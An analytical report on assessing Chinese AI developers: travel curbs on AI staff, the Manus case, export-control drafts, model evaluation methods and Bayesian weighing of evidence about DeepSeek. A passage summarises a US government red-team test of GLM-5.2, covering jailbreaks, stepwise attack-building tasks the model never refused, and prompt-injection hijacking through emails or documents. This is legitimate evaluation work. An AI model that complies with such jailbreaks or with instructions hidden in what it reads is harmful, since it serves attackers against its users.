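The rule for who needs permission to travel is vague. Officials choose people by strategic importance rather than job title or employer, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), so outsiders can't tell from a staff page who is covered. Nor do outsiders know how far the measures reach within the industry, according to heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. The Next Web says the group might grow to several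 thousand researchers but gives no count of its current size.

The refusal rate is the most important missing number. If officials approve nearly every trip within a week, the rule is a nuisance, and engineers will keep attending conferences. But they will miss most conferences if approval takes three months, even if officials refuse no requests.

### Manus and the fear of losing a company

The founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, started the company in China and later moved it to Singapore. In December 2025, the American company Meta set out to buy it for about $2 billion. For Chinese officials this was close to a worst case, because an American competitor would gain technology and engineers from China through a third country.

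In March 2026, regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving, according to Reuters reports summarised by TrendForce. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a proposed acquisition that regulators blocked, but analysts told Reuters the order was unusual because the deal was already complete. By late September Meta had started to separate the two companies' operations and data.

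The founders looked into raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy Manus back. One plan would turn it into a Chinese joint venture and perhaps list it in Hong Kong, and a listing would at least give outsiders a prospectus.

The Manus case most likely helped officials who already wanted tighter rules. It can't explain how the controls began, because DeepSeek's staff were handing in passports nine months before Meta moved to acquire Manus. It does look like the trigger for the May approval rule, which came to light a month after the order to Meta and addresses the same worry. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) covers the two together. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the curbs were not necessarily linked to the case, and Newtalk reports no evidence that Manus directly caused the family rule.

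Until 2026, an assessor could assume that a Chinese founder in Singapore was fairly free to talk. The case weakened that assumption, because Xiao and Ji had moved their company out of China and still went to Beijing when regulators called them in. A founder with relatives, shares or former colleagues in China has reason to be as careful about talking in Singapore as in China.

### What the September regulation changes

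The State Council published the regulation, Order No. 841, on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) is a short official summary in English. For the regulation's wording, English readers will need Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which sets a human-edited machine translation beside the Chinese text.

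None of its 19 articles mentions AI, employers who hold passports, approval before a trip, or families. Article 4 sets out three grounds on which the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving:

- **Border offences.** The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts six months to three years.
- **Offences abroad.** The person broke the law while abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests. The ban again lasts six months to three years, counted from the person's return.
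- **Technology.** The person broke rules on export control or on the import and export of technology, and this may endanger industrial or technological security. The Ministry of Commerce or another central body decides, and the text sets no time limit.

The technology ground is the one that concerns AI staff. It requires a breach of the rules but, unlike the ground on border offences, doesn't require prior punishment for that breach. A ministry could apparently decide by itself that an engineer broke the rules and must stay in China.

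Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the regulation creates no new system of exit approval and the authorities may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even without a breach of export-control rules. It cites the Manus ban as the kind of measure that now has stronger legal support. The wording favours Song and Guan, since every ground in Article 4 involves an offence, but CISTEC may still be right about how the article is applied in practice. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports the views of two political scientists in Singapore. Dylan Loh thought the rules sent a message about leaks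 in sensitive areas. Chong Ja Ian said that outsiders would learn how China applies its "wide remit" only from actual cases.

Song and Guan also distinguish company travel controls from official exit bans, which news stories tend to merge. A company that keeps an employee's passport or insists on approving a trip is using an internal procedure. An exit ban takes effect at the border only after a competent authority has issued it and told the immigration service. An engineer who defies the company may lose the job but could still board the plane with a valid passport. An employer's permission also doesn't lift an official ban.

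The authorities must give anyone they bar from leaving the country written notice of the facts, the reasons and how to appeal, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases will often fit that exception, so an engineer could learn of a ban only at the airport, without being told why, and be unable to explain the absence to a foreign host.

Officials from the justice ministry, the police ministry and the immigration service explained the rules on the day they were published. They said that some people had left the country under false pretences to work in gambling or telephone fraud, and that others had illegally transferred technology after leaving. On 11 September, as rumours spread that ordinary people would soon be unable to travel, the Ministry of Justice called this a misreading and said that trips for tourism, family, business and study would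 continue as before. The text of the rules supports this for most people. The ministry didn't address the reported approval rule for AI staff, who are a tiny share of travellers but probably have the most reason to worry.

Asia Times interprets the regulation as targeting experienced engineers who might leak know-how, as well as tourists bound for "high-risk" countries such as Japan. Officers may warn citizens about such countries and try to dissuade them from visiting the most dangerous ones. If Beijing placed a host country in the most dangerous category, its conferences would lose speakers from China even without a formal travel ban.

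The regulation will probably have its largest effect through companies' legal departments. Song and Guan advise technology companies to include foreign travel in their export-control procedures, with written records and clear limits on what staff may discuss. They list AI researchers among those who need particular attention, and they ask whether a conversation, a portable device or remote access to a system could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Since 2020, China's catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as personalised recommendation based on data analysis. An engineer can explain a published paper without disclosing anything new, but a cautious lawyer would want to be asked before the engineer described how the team fixed a training failure that it never wrote up.

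### What people reveal that documents don't

Conversation helps most with assessing safety work, because the developers publish so little about it. A researcher can say how many colleagues test models for dangerous abilities and how long before release they get a new model. The most useful question may be whether a test has ever delayed a launch. If the researcher names the model, describes the problem and recounts an argument with the product team, the testing probably took place, but a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously is no more informative in person than on its website.

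Disagreement inside a company also rarely shows up in writing. A technical paper presents a single argument under all its authors' names, even if half of them had doubts about it. Over dinner, people will often say that a colleague's favourite approach is a dead end.

Working culture matters for forecasts of what a developer can do next. Job postings show that a company wants engineers to tune chips, but an employee can describe how long teams wait for computing time, who decides which experiments run first, and why colleagues left.

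Foreigners meet a biased sample of AI staff. The people they meet usually speak English, like foreigners and have an employer who trusts them in public. Those who come to a safety workshop care about safety, so an assessor who has met four of them may wrongly conclude that the whole company does. Travel controls worsen the bias by keeping the people who know most from going abroad. A junior engineer who can still fly to Singapore may never have seen the safety results for the model that assessors are asking about.

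Former employees abroad can fill some of the gap. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, Nusca reports. CryptoRank suggests that the curbs may push ambitious engineers to decide early in their careers whether to leave. If engineers start leaving earlier, there will be more abroad to talk to, but they will have left before learning much.

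### Have Chinese AI staff stopped coming to conferences?

The public evidence is thin. The Wall Street Journal's 2025 report on the travel advice mentioned two cases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another large start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Liang rarely appears in public even in China, so his absence from Paris is weak evidence that the advice kept him away.

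One way to check whether company staff are having trouble travelling is to compare who presented papers at the same large conference before and after May 2026. The comparison would cover every paper with an author from Alibaba, DeepSeek or another affected company. Recorded talks often show who presented. If the usual presenter changes from a company employee to a co-author at a foreign university, that is some evidence of trouble travelling. Lists of accepted papers aren't enough, because a paper can appear in the programme while its authors stay at home.

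A drop in Chinese researchers' attendance at conferences wouldn't by itself show whether Chinese or American rules caused it. Many Chinese researchers can't get American visas in time, or at all. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because of visa problems. Comparing attendance at meetings in the United States and Singapore would help, since a Chinese exit rule should reduce attendance in both countries, while American visa problems should mainly reduce it in the United States.

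### Where meetings can still happen

| Setting | Whom an assessor can expect to meet | Main limit | Risk to Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences in mainland China | Company staff of all ranks, officials, scholars | Organisers choose speakers and topics | No exit needed; private talks with foreigners may attract attention |
| Hong Kong | Investors, scholars, managers of listed developers | Some mainland staff need approval to cross | Questions about the purpose of the trip |
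| Singapore | Researchers at international conferences, founders who have moved | Exit approval, cost | Suspicion of planning to relocate |
| Expert dialogues | Senior academics, policy advisers, some company staff | Few working engineers; rules against quoting | Lower if the employer has approved the event |
| Remote calls | Anyone willing to join | Little trust; people hold back | A record of the call; talk may count as a technology transfer |

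Conferences in mainland China are now the best place to meet people who can't leave the country. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which the Asia Society's contributors attended in July 2026, visitors can compare several developers in a day and ask staff at each stand the same question. The answers on the exhibition floor are mostly sales talk, so side meetings are better, especially small technical ones where engineers discuss work they have already published. China's exit bans can also apply to visitors. Chong pointed to the case of Min Zin, the American analyst in custody since June, as a reminder of how widely China might use them.

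Most foreigners can enter Hong Kong easily, but for a mainland engineer, going there counts as leaving the mainland. The chip executive's account suggests that officials treat the trip much like one abroad, at least for staff with access to secrets. Hong Kong remains a good place to meet investors and the finance staff of Z.ai and MiniMax, both listed there. They know about revenue and computing costs but will rarely know how a model behaved in testing.

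Singapore hosted two of the main AI research conferences, ICLR in April 2025 and AAAI in January 2026. Chinese and American scientists also worked there on the Singapore Consensus, a joint list of priorities for AI safety research published in 2025. Since Manus moved to Singapore, however, a Chinese founder who spends a lot of time there may have to explain at home that their company isn't about to do the same.

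Expert dialogues are small private meetings, usually held under a rule that participants may use what they hear but not say who said it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. They met in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, so most of the Chinese participants did not have to leave the country. These meetings are useful for learning what senior scientists worry about and where they disagree with foreign colleagues. They are poor evidence of what a given company does, because more professors attend than people who run the company's tests. Any joint statement is a compromise and does not bind developers.

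Government talks are even further removed from the engineers, and they don't give outside assessors anyone to question. Sing Tao Daily reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026 and agreed to meet again by the end of November. The newspaper calls this the first formal dialogue on the subject, although officials from the two countries had already met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Such talks could eventually make it easier for scientists to get permission to travel.

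A remote call avoids travel but loses most of the benefits of meeting in person. People who have never met are less frank, and they are unlikely to criticise their employer on a recorded platform. Calls work best as a follow-up with someone the assessor already knows, to check one fact or ask what a sentence in a paper means. The Chinese participant should choose the platform, since a foreign one may require them to use a VPN.

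In any of these settings, an assessor can reduce the danger to the other person by sending questions in advance, sticking to published work unless the other person goes further, and inviting them through their institution where possible. The drawback of going through the institution is that an engineer whose employer has read the questions will give approved answers, and the assessor should record that alongside the answers.

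## Testing models and reading publications in place of access

Chinese engineers may be unable to travel or speak freely, but many of the models they build are open-weight, so anyone can download a working copy. An outside assessor can do this without a visa, a Chinese phone number or a source in China. Few industries allow this kind of access. A foreign analyst can buy a Chinese electric car and take it apart, but can't learn much about a shipyard without visiting it.

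The difficulty is that an assessor usually wants to judge the company, and a model is only one of the things a company makes.

### What each kind of material shows

Engineers can learn the most from open-weight models. From the files, they can see the network's structure and count its parameters, the values that training adjusts. They can then run the model thousands of times, retrain it to remove its refusals, and return to the same copy a year later.

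A model's published files don't record how the company made them. On 30 June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan trained it entirely on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips, according to Trivium China (2026). Anyone who downloads the model can count the parameters, but they can't check the claim about the chips this way, because weights look much the same whichever company's processors produced them.

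A paid interface, or API, lets outsiders send questions to a model on the developer's own servers. It is often the only way to test a closed model. Testers can see the price, the speed and what customers receive, including the effect of any filters the company has added. They may also get access earlier. According to a headline in China AI News Digest (2026), Meituan opened a trillion-parameter model for testing in April, two months before the LongCat-2.0 release. If that was the same model, testers could use it before people waiting for the download.

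Technical reports explain choices that testing can't recover, such as why a team picked one training method over another. They also name their authors, which helps show who works at the company. The company decides what goes in, but outsiders can check some of it. According to Chinese press coverage, DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, accepts up to a million tokens (word fragments) of input, and uses a method that reduces the computing and memory it needs. An engineer with the weights can test all of these claims, but no outsider can test a statement about how the company collected its training text.

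Published code is usually for running a model, and sometimes includes tools for training one. Other engineers can use it to check whether a claimed speed-up is real. Developers seldom publish everything needed to repeat the training, and they almost never publish the training data.

None of this material covers the company's unreleased models, which may be its best. It also doesn't show who argued for delaying a release or who overruled them. A report may give the cost of one training run, as DeepSeek's did, but leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. If a ministry gave the company instructions, an outsider will at most see their effect on the model, and other causes could produce the same effect.

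### The American test of GLM-5.2

The most detailed public evaluation of a Chinese model in 2026 was *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, using the settings Z.ai recommends. To check for mistakes in its setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

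The table gives a selection of the results, as percentages. GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with restricted access.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
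| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Yes | 21.4 | Not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the science questions, the Chinese models score within a few points of the American ones. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they score little more than half as high. Contamination could explain the difference, if the models were trained on the public questions or something close to them. But the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public, so part of the explanation must be that easy tests no longer separate strong models. An assessor who sees a Chinese model "matching" an American one should first check whether all the models score above 90 on that test.

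The private test also let CAISI check Z.ai's advertising. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding abilities roughly between those of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On its own software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI combined its results with a method from school testing, item response theory. It gives each model one ability score, θ, and each task one difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

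p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a task that one model solves half the time is one that a model 400 points higher solves about 91 percent of the time. CAISI fitted the scores to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, then looked for the American model with a similar score. For GLM-5.2 this was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts the Chinese model about six months behind. In cyberattack skills the closest match was Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months.

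In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. That doesn't mean the gap shrank by two months between April and June, because the models come from different companies and a lag measured this way can jump whenever an American company releases something. A single ability score also hides a model's strong and weak subjects, as the difference between four months and six shows. The lag doesn't show why DeepSeek is behind, either. It could be short of chips, have worse data, or be holding back a better model.

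### What CAISI found on safety

GLM-5.2's safety results were mixed. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step with no stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

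GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second experiment is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.

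For the safety tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters that the companies run alongside the model. It tested the Chinese models without added filters because someone who downloads them would run them that way. This comparison is useful to an official worried about what a criminal could do with each product, but it doesn't show which company takes more care over its own service, since Z.ai may run filters that CAISI never encountered.

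CAISI also has an interest in the result. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Commerce Department also runs American export controls on chips. However, the GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't read like propaganda. It calls the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its finding on hijacking is also favorable to Z.ai.

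Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat much of the work. CAISI ran its agent tests in Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and several of the benchmarks are public. The private benchmarks are harder to check, and they contributed most to the less flattering findings. A test of the same model by the UK institute, or by Concordia AI in Beijing, would help to show how much the results depend on who runs the tests.

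### Downloaded weights or a hosted service?

CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own interface might give different results from CAISI's tests, especially on safety. An assessor has to choose one method or pay for both.

Tests on downloaded weights tend to make a model look weaker than it is. Large models are hard to run, and a wrong setting can lower scores without causing an obvious error. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Many people also run compressed versions, which need less memory but can score lower. CAISI used a compressed version too, but only because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its customers. Testers also commonly blame the company for missing filters that they left out themselves.

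Testing a hosted service avoids the setup problems, but the tester can't be sure which model is answering. The company may change the model from one day to the next, send easy questions to a cheaper one, or give foreign customers a different version. In an extreme case, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude. If this is true, someone who tested Moonshot's service at the time may have been evaluating Claude. Testing through independent hosting companies adds further uncertainty because they choose their own settings.

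Testing a model through its developer's hosted service also sends the developer the test questions. This is harmless for school mathematics problems, but a private benchmark stops being private, and a list of sensitive biology questions is unsafe to leave on another company's server in any country.

The best approach, where the budget allows, is to ask both the same questions, several times each because answers vary.

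| Downloaded weights | Hosted service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Training produced the refusal, though the service may have a filter too |
| Answers | Refuses | The company filters its service |
| Refuses | Answers | Different versions, or different hidden instructions |
| Answers | Answers | Nobody blocked this, by choice or by oversight |

This works for political censorship as well as for dangerous requests. In 2025, NIST listed censorship among the shortcomings of DeepSeek's models. If the censorship is in the weights, it affects users everywhere, even those who run the model on their own computers. If it is only in the service, the company has probably added a filter to satisfy a regulator, and users can avoid it by downloading the model.

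### From the model to the company

An assessor can't tell from the released model file why GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack. Z.ai may have decided that security professionals need this help. It may have tested for the problem, found it, and released the model anyway because a competitor was about to launch. Or it may not have tested at all. Z.ai would be a very different company to do business with in each case, even though the file would be the same.

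Good results are ambiguous too. The Z.ai model's resistance to 31 known hijacking attacks suggests that someone at the company trained it against them, but a model can also pick up some caution from training on the answers of another company's model, even if its own developer has no serious safety team. The censorship findings are similarly ambiguous. A model may avoid a subject because an official gave an order, because the company guessed what officials wanted, or because the Chinese text it learned from avoids the subject too.

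Tests can still rule out some claims. CAISI's results make it hard to argue that Z.ai did no safety work, because a model without safety training would not refuse most crude hacking requests. The claim that Z.ai's safeguards reliably prevent help with cyberattacks is equally hard to defend.

Comparing successive versions of a model gives better evidence about a developer's conduct than testing one version. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. If that model refuses the ten attack tasks, the company probably knew about the problem and cared enough to fix it. If it doesn't, Z.ai can't easily claim it didn't know, since CAISI published the finding in July. An assessor could run this comparison without contacting Z.ai, though it would still be worth asking the company to explain the result.

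### What developers disclose about themselves

Developers mostly publish what attracts customers. Z.ai announced strong coding scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that the company had reported no results for cyberattack skills, agent security or safeguards. The omission is odd for agent security, because the model's hijacking results were good. Z.ai either hadn't run such tests or didn't think customers would care.

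A typical release gives the model's size, the length of input it accepts, benchmark scores, a licence and a price. Some developers also give the number of chips, as Meituan did, which is more than is usual in the industry. Developers rarely identify their sources of training data, describe tests for dangerous abilities or name who approved the release.

It is hard to tell whether disclosure has grown or shrunk since 2025, and the answer depends on the subject. Financial disclosure has clearly grown for Z.ai and MiniMax because both are now listed. CAISI could report that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. On safety, an encouraging sign came in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. Referees had asked for more detail, and the published version included more about training data and safety than the original. But Z.ai's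 release nine months later had nothing comparable on safeguards, and two releases from two companies are too few to show a trend.

A fair measurement would check one developer's reports from early 2025 and late 2026 for the same items, such as chips, quantity of data, safety tests and known failures. It would also need to cover American companies, because otherwise an assessor might mistake an industry-wide practice for a Chinese one.

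### The talks of mid-2026 and the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the state planning commission attended, along with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the sources said the discussion covered both closed models and more open ones, and that any limits might apply only to future models. None of the companies or agencies commented.

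The United States had just done something similar. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese software.

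What China proposed on 16 October was milder than the July talks had suggested. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The treatment depends on how a model reaches foreigners:

- **Hosted access.** Interfaces, apps and websites fall outside the controls, as do small versions that run on a user's own device.
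- **Open release.** Publishing a listed technology needs a licence, but the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic approval, more or less as soon as a company files.
- **Installation abroad.** Setting up a restricted model on foreign premises needs a licence, with easier terms if the developer uses its own cloud there.
- **Technology already public.** Anything already in open releases or academic papers stays outside the catalogue.

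The ministry justified the revision partly on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said that software that writes and alters malicious code by itself could reach criminals or other hostile groups, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. Xinhua also quotes the ministry as calling the revision routine and not directed at any country. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) argued that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

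*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports in English the thresholds for large models given by a social media account linked to state television. The thresholds are more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability in the global top ten. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave China at all, and training on "important data" would make a model of any size restricted.

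DeepSeek V4 and LongCat-2.0 each have 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit. The top-ten rule is more likely to cover the models that foreign evaluators most want to see, but it is unclear whose ranking would count.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, though neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote. That sounds more like permission than the filing the ministry had described, which exporters could decide whether they needed to make. If officials can in practice hold up a registration, China already has a licensing system for open-weight models.

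Public consultation on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries do not seem to have issued a final catalogue since. Model releases have continued, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described GLM-5.3 as downloadable six days after the draft appeared.

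### What a limit would cost outside evaluators

The draft puts controls on model weights but not on hosted services, and weights are more useful to evaluators. This matters little while approval stays automatic. If officials began refusing licences for the strongest models, evaluators could no longer test those models on their own servers, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They would have to send their private questions to the developer and accept whatever version it served, and they could not test what the model does once its refusals are removed.

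That last test would matter less, because criminals couldn't download the model either. But evaluators could no longer repeat an old experiment once the company had replaced the model. If hosted access also closed, which the July talks left possible, they would have only technical reports and whatever a Chinese colleague could lawfully tell them.

The thresholds could reduce disclosure even if China never refuses a licence. A developer close to 10²⁶ operations has a reason not to publish how much computing it used, and one with mixed sources of training data has a reason to describe them vaguely. A company that wants to stay out of the top ten might stop advertising its best scores, though investors would dislike that.

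No rule can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so an evaluator who expects to need a model later should save the weights on the day of release, with the licence, the recommended settings and a checksum (a short code that shows whether a file has changed). Evaluators should also save published assessments, because they can change after publication. CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so somebody evidently edited it after the date on the cover.

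## Weighing incomplete evidence: worked calculations and the DeepSeek case

An assessor who has tried every channel usually has a few solid documents, several news stories and some searches that found nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight to give each of these. The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative, and real estimates will be rougher. Rough estimates are still useful, because to make them the assessor has to judge how good a search was and count how many separate sources there are.

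### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an assessor estimates a 30 percent chance that a developer has a hidden state shareholder, then searches the ownership records and finds no such shareholder.

If 300 of 1,000 developers like this one have a hidden state shareholder, a search that reveals such shareholders 90 percent of the time will find 270 and miss 30. It will also find nothing at the 700 developers that have none, so 730 searches will come back empty. Only 30 of those 730 developers have a state shareholder, so after an empty search the assessor's estimate of the chance that this developer has one should fall from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

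If the search reveals a hidden shareholder only 40 percent of the time, it misses 180 of the 300. Then 180 of 880 empty searches are wrong, and the belief should fall only to about 20 percent. (Both calculations assume that the search never reports a state shareholder who isn't there.)

So the assessor needs to estimate the detection rate before drawing conclusions from an empty result. The rate might be 90 percent for a developer whose owners all file in China, and 40 percent for one with a parent in the Cayman Islands. The assessor can estimate it by running the same search on ten companies whose prospectuses list a state shareholder and counting how often the search finds that shareholder.

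Repeating a weak search helps only if the new search could find something the old one missed. Two independent searches, each with a 40 percent chance of finding evidence that exists, would lower the belief to about 13 percent if both found nothing. But Qichacha and Tianyancha repackage the same official filings, so after an empty result from one, an empty result from the other should barely change the belief.

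### Three stories, one source

Odds are easier to work with for news reports. A 30 percent belief is odds of 3 to 7. If a newspaper would be three times as likely to publish a claim that was true as one that was false, one report multiplies the odds by three, to 9 to 7, or about 56 percent. A second independent report raises them to 27 to 7 (79 percent), and a third to 81 to 7 (92 percent).

If all three newspapers are repeating one anonymous source, the odds should move only once, and the answer stays at 56 percent.

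Often an assessor can't tell whether outlets copied each other or each found its own source. If the two are equally likely before the stories are compared, and any original source would make the claim 60 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false, the probability that the claim is true is about 63 percent. This is lower than 74 percent, the midpoint of the estimates for the two situations, because three matching stories are more likely when outlets copy each other, so the match makes copying the more probable explanation.

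### DeepSeek's ownership

DeepSeek is a good test case because later evidence has settled some of the claims outsiders made about it. It became famous in January 2025, when it released its R1 model and investors sold Nvidia shares for fear that AI would need fewer chips.

At the time, most outsiders relied on the business press and described DeepSeek as a private company funded by High-Flyer. That description was accurate until DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026. According to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026), the deal valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion and made it China's most valuable AI start-up.

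Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang kept control after the change. Investors other than the national AI fund gave up their votes and had to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner. These terms come from Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site that summarised a paywalled article in The Information. Before the round, Liang turned down a large company that wanted a 20 percent stake, according to the Chinese business site 36Kr.

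The main risk here is relying on an old article, since "funded by High-Flyer" was accurate in May 2026 but misleading by July. Lost access and careless reading did little damage. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) avoids the problem of outdated information by covering both High-Flyer's original role and the later backing from Tencent and CATL. Outsiders still don't know whether the reported terms are complete.

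### The cost of training V3

The best-known claim of January 2025 was that DeepSeek had built a leading model for less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model underlying R1. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. Directly below, DeepSeek stated that the total excluded the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design and data.

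Many readers took the figure as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) still described DeepSeek's 2025 models as the product of a "relatively tiny budget".

Later checks support the narrow figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from general formulas that a model of V3's size, trained on the 14.8 trillion tokens of text DeepSeek says it used, should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate was much lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing. Both estimates depend on DeepSeek's token count, which no outsider can verify, so the check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other but can't confirm that all of them are true.

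*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open American model, puts the cost of training at $2.75 million, also at $2 per chip-hour, but its developers chose to report elapsed time because they thought it more representative. At one stage they tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 chip-hours in total. DeepSeek lists only 5,000 for all of V3's post-training, the stage after the main run. The two models went through different kinds of post-training, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek understated anything, but a figure for the final run alone would leave out trials like these.

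DeepSeek's full spending is still unknown. The famous error about it was a misreading, made worse by haste. A sentence that would have prevented the error had been publicly available online, in English, for a month before the panic.

### Which chips trained V3?

DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year until October 2023. Some outsiders suspected that it had a much larger stock, including banned chips, and a figure of 50,000 circulated. Three unnamed sources told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek could still get the banned H100 but had far fewer than 50,000 high-end chips, according to Asia Times. The 2,048 and 50,000 figures are compatible, because a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run.

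It is still unknown whether DeepSeek used H100s for V3 and left them out of its report. Gregory Allen, who testified to Congress on the subject in 2025, pointed out that disclosing them would have meant admitting to something illegal under American law. Searching DeepSeek's papers for a mention of banned chips therefore has a very low detection rate, and finding none should not change anyone's mind. The best later test can show that V3 used Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, but it can't tell an H800 from an H100 because both belong to that generation.

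### Which chips trained V4?

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwell chips. American rules keep these chips, the generation after Hopper, out of China. Smugglers had reportedly installed servers containing the chips in countries that may buy them, then taken the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia called such reports "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

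In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters much the same about the chips, adding that they were probably in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the US government got this information. The official also expected DeepSeek to claim it had used Huawei's chips (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*). The Chinese embassy replied with a general objection to export controls (Deccan Herald).

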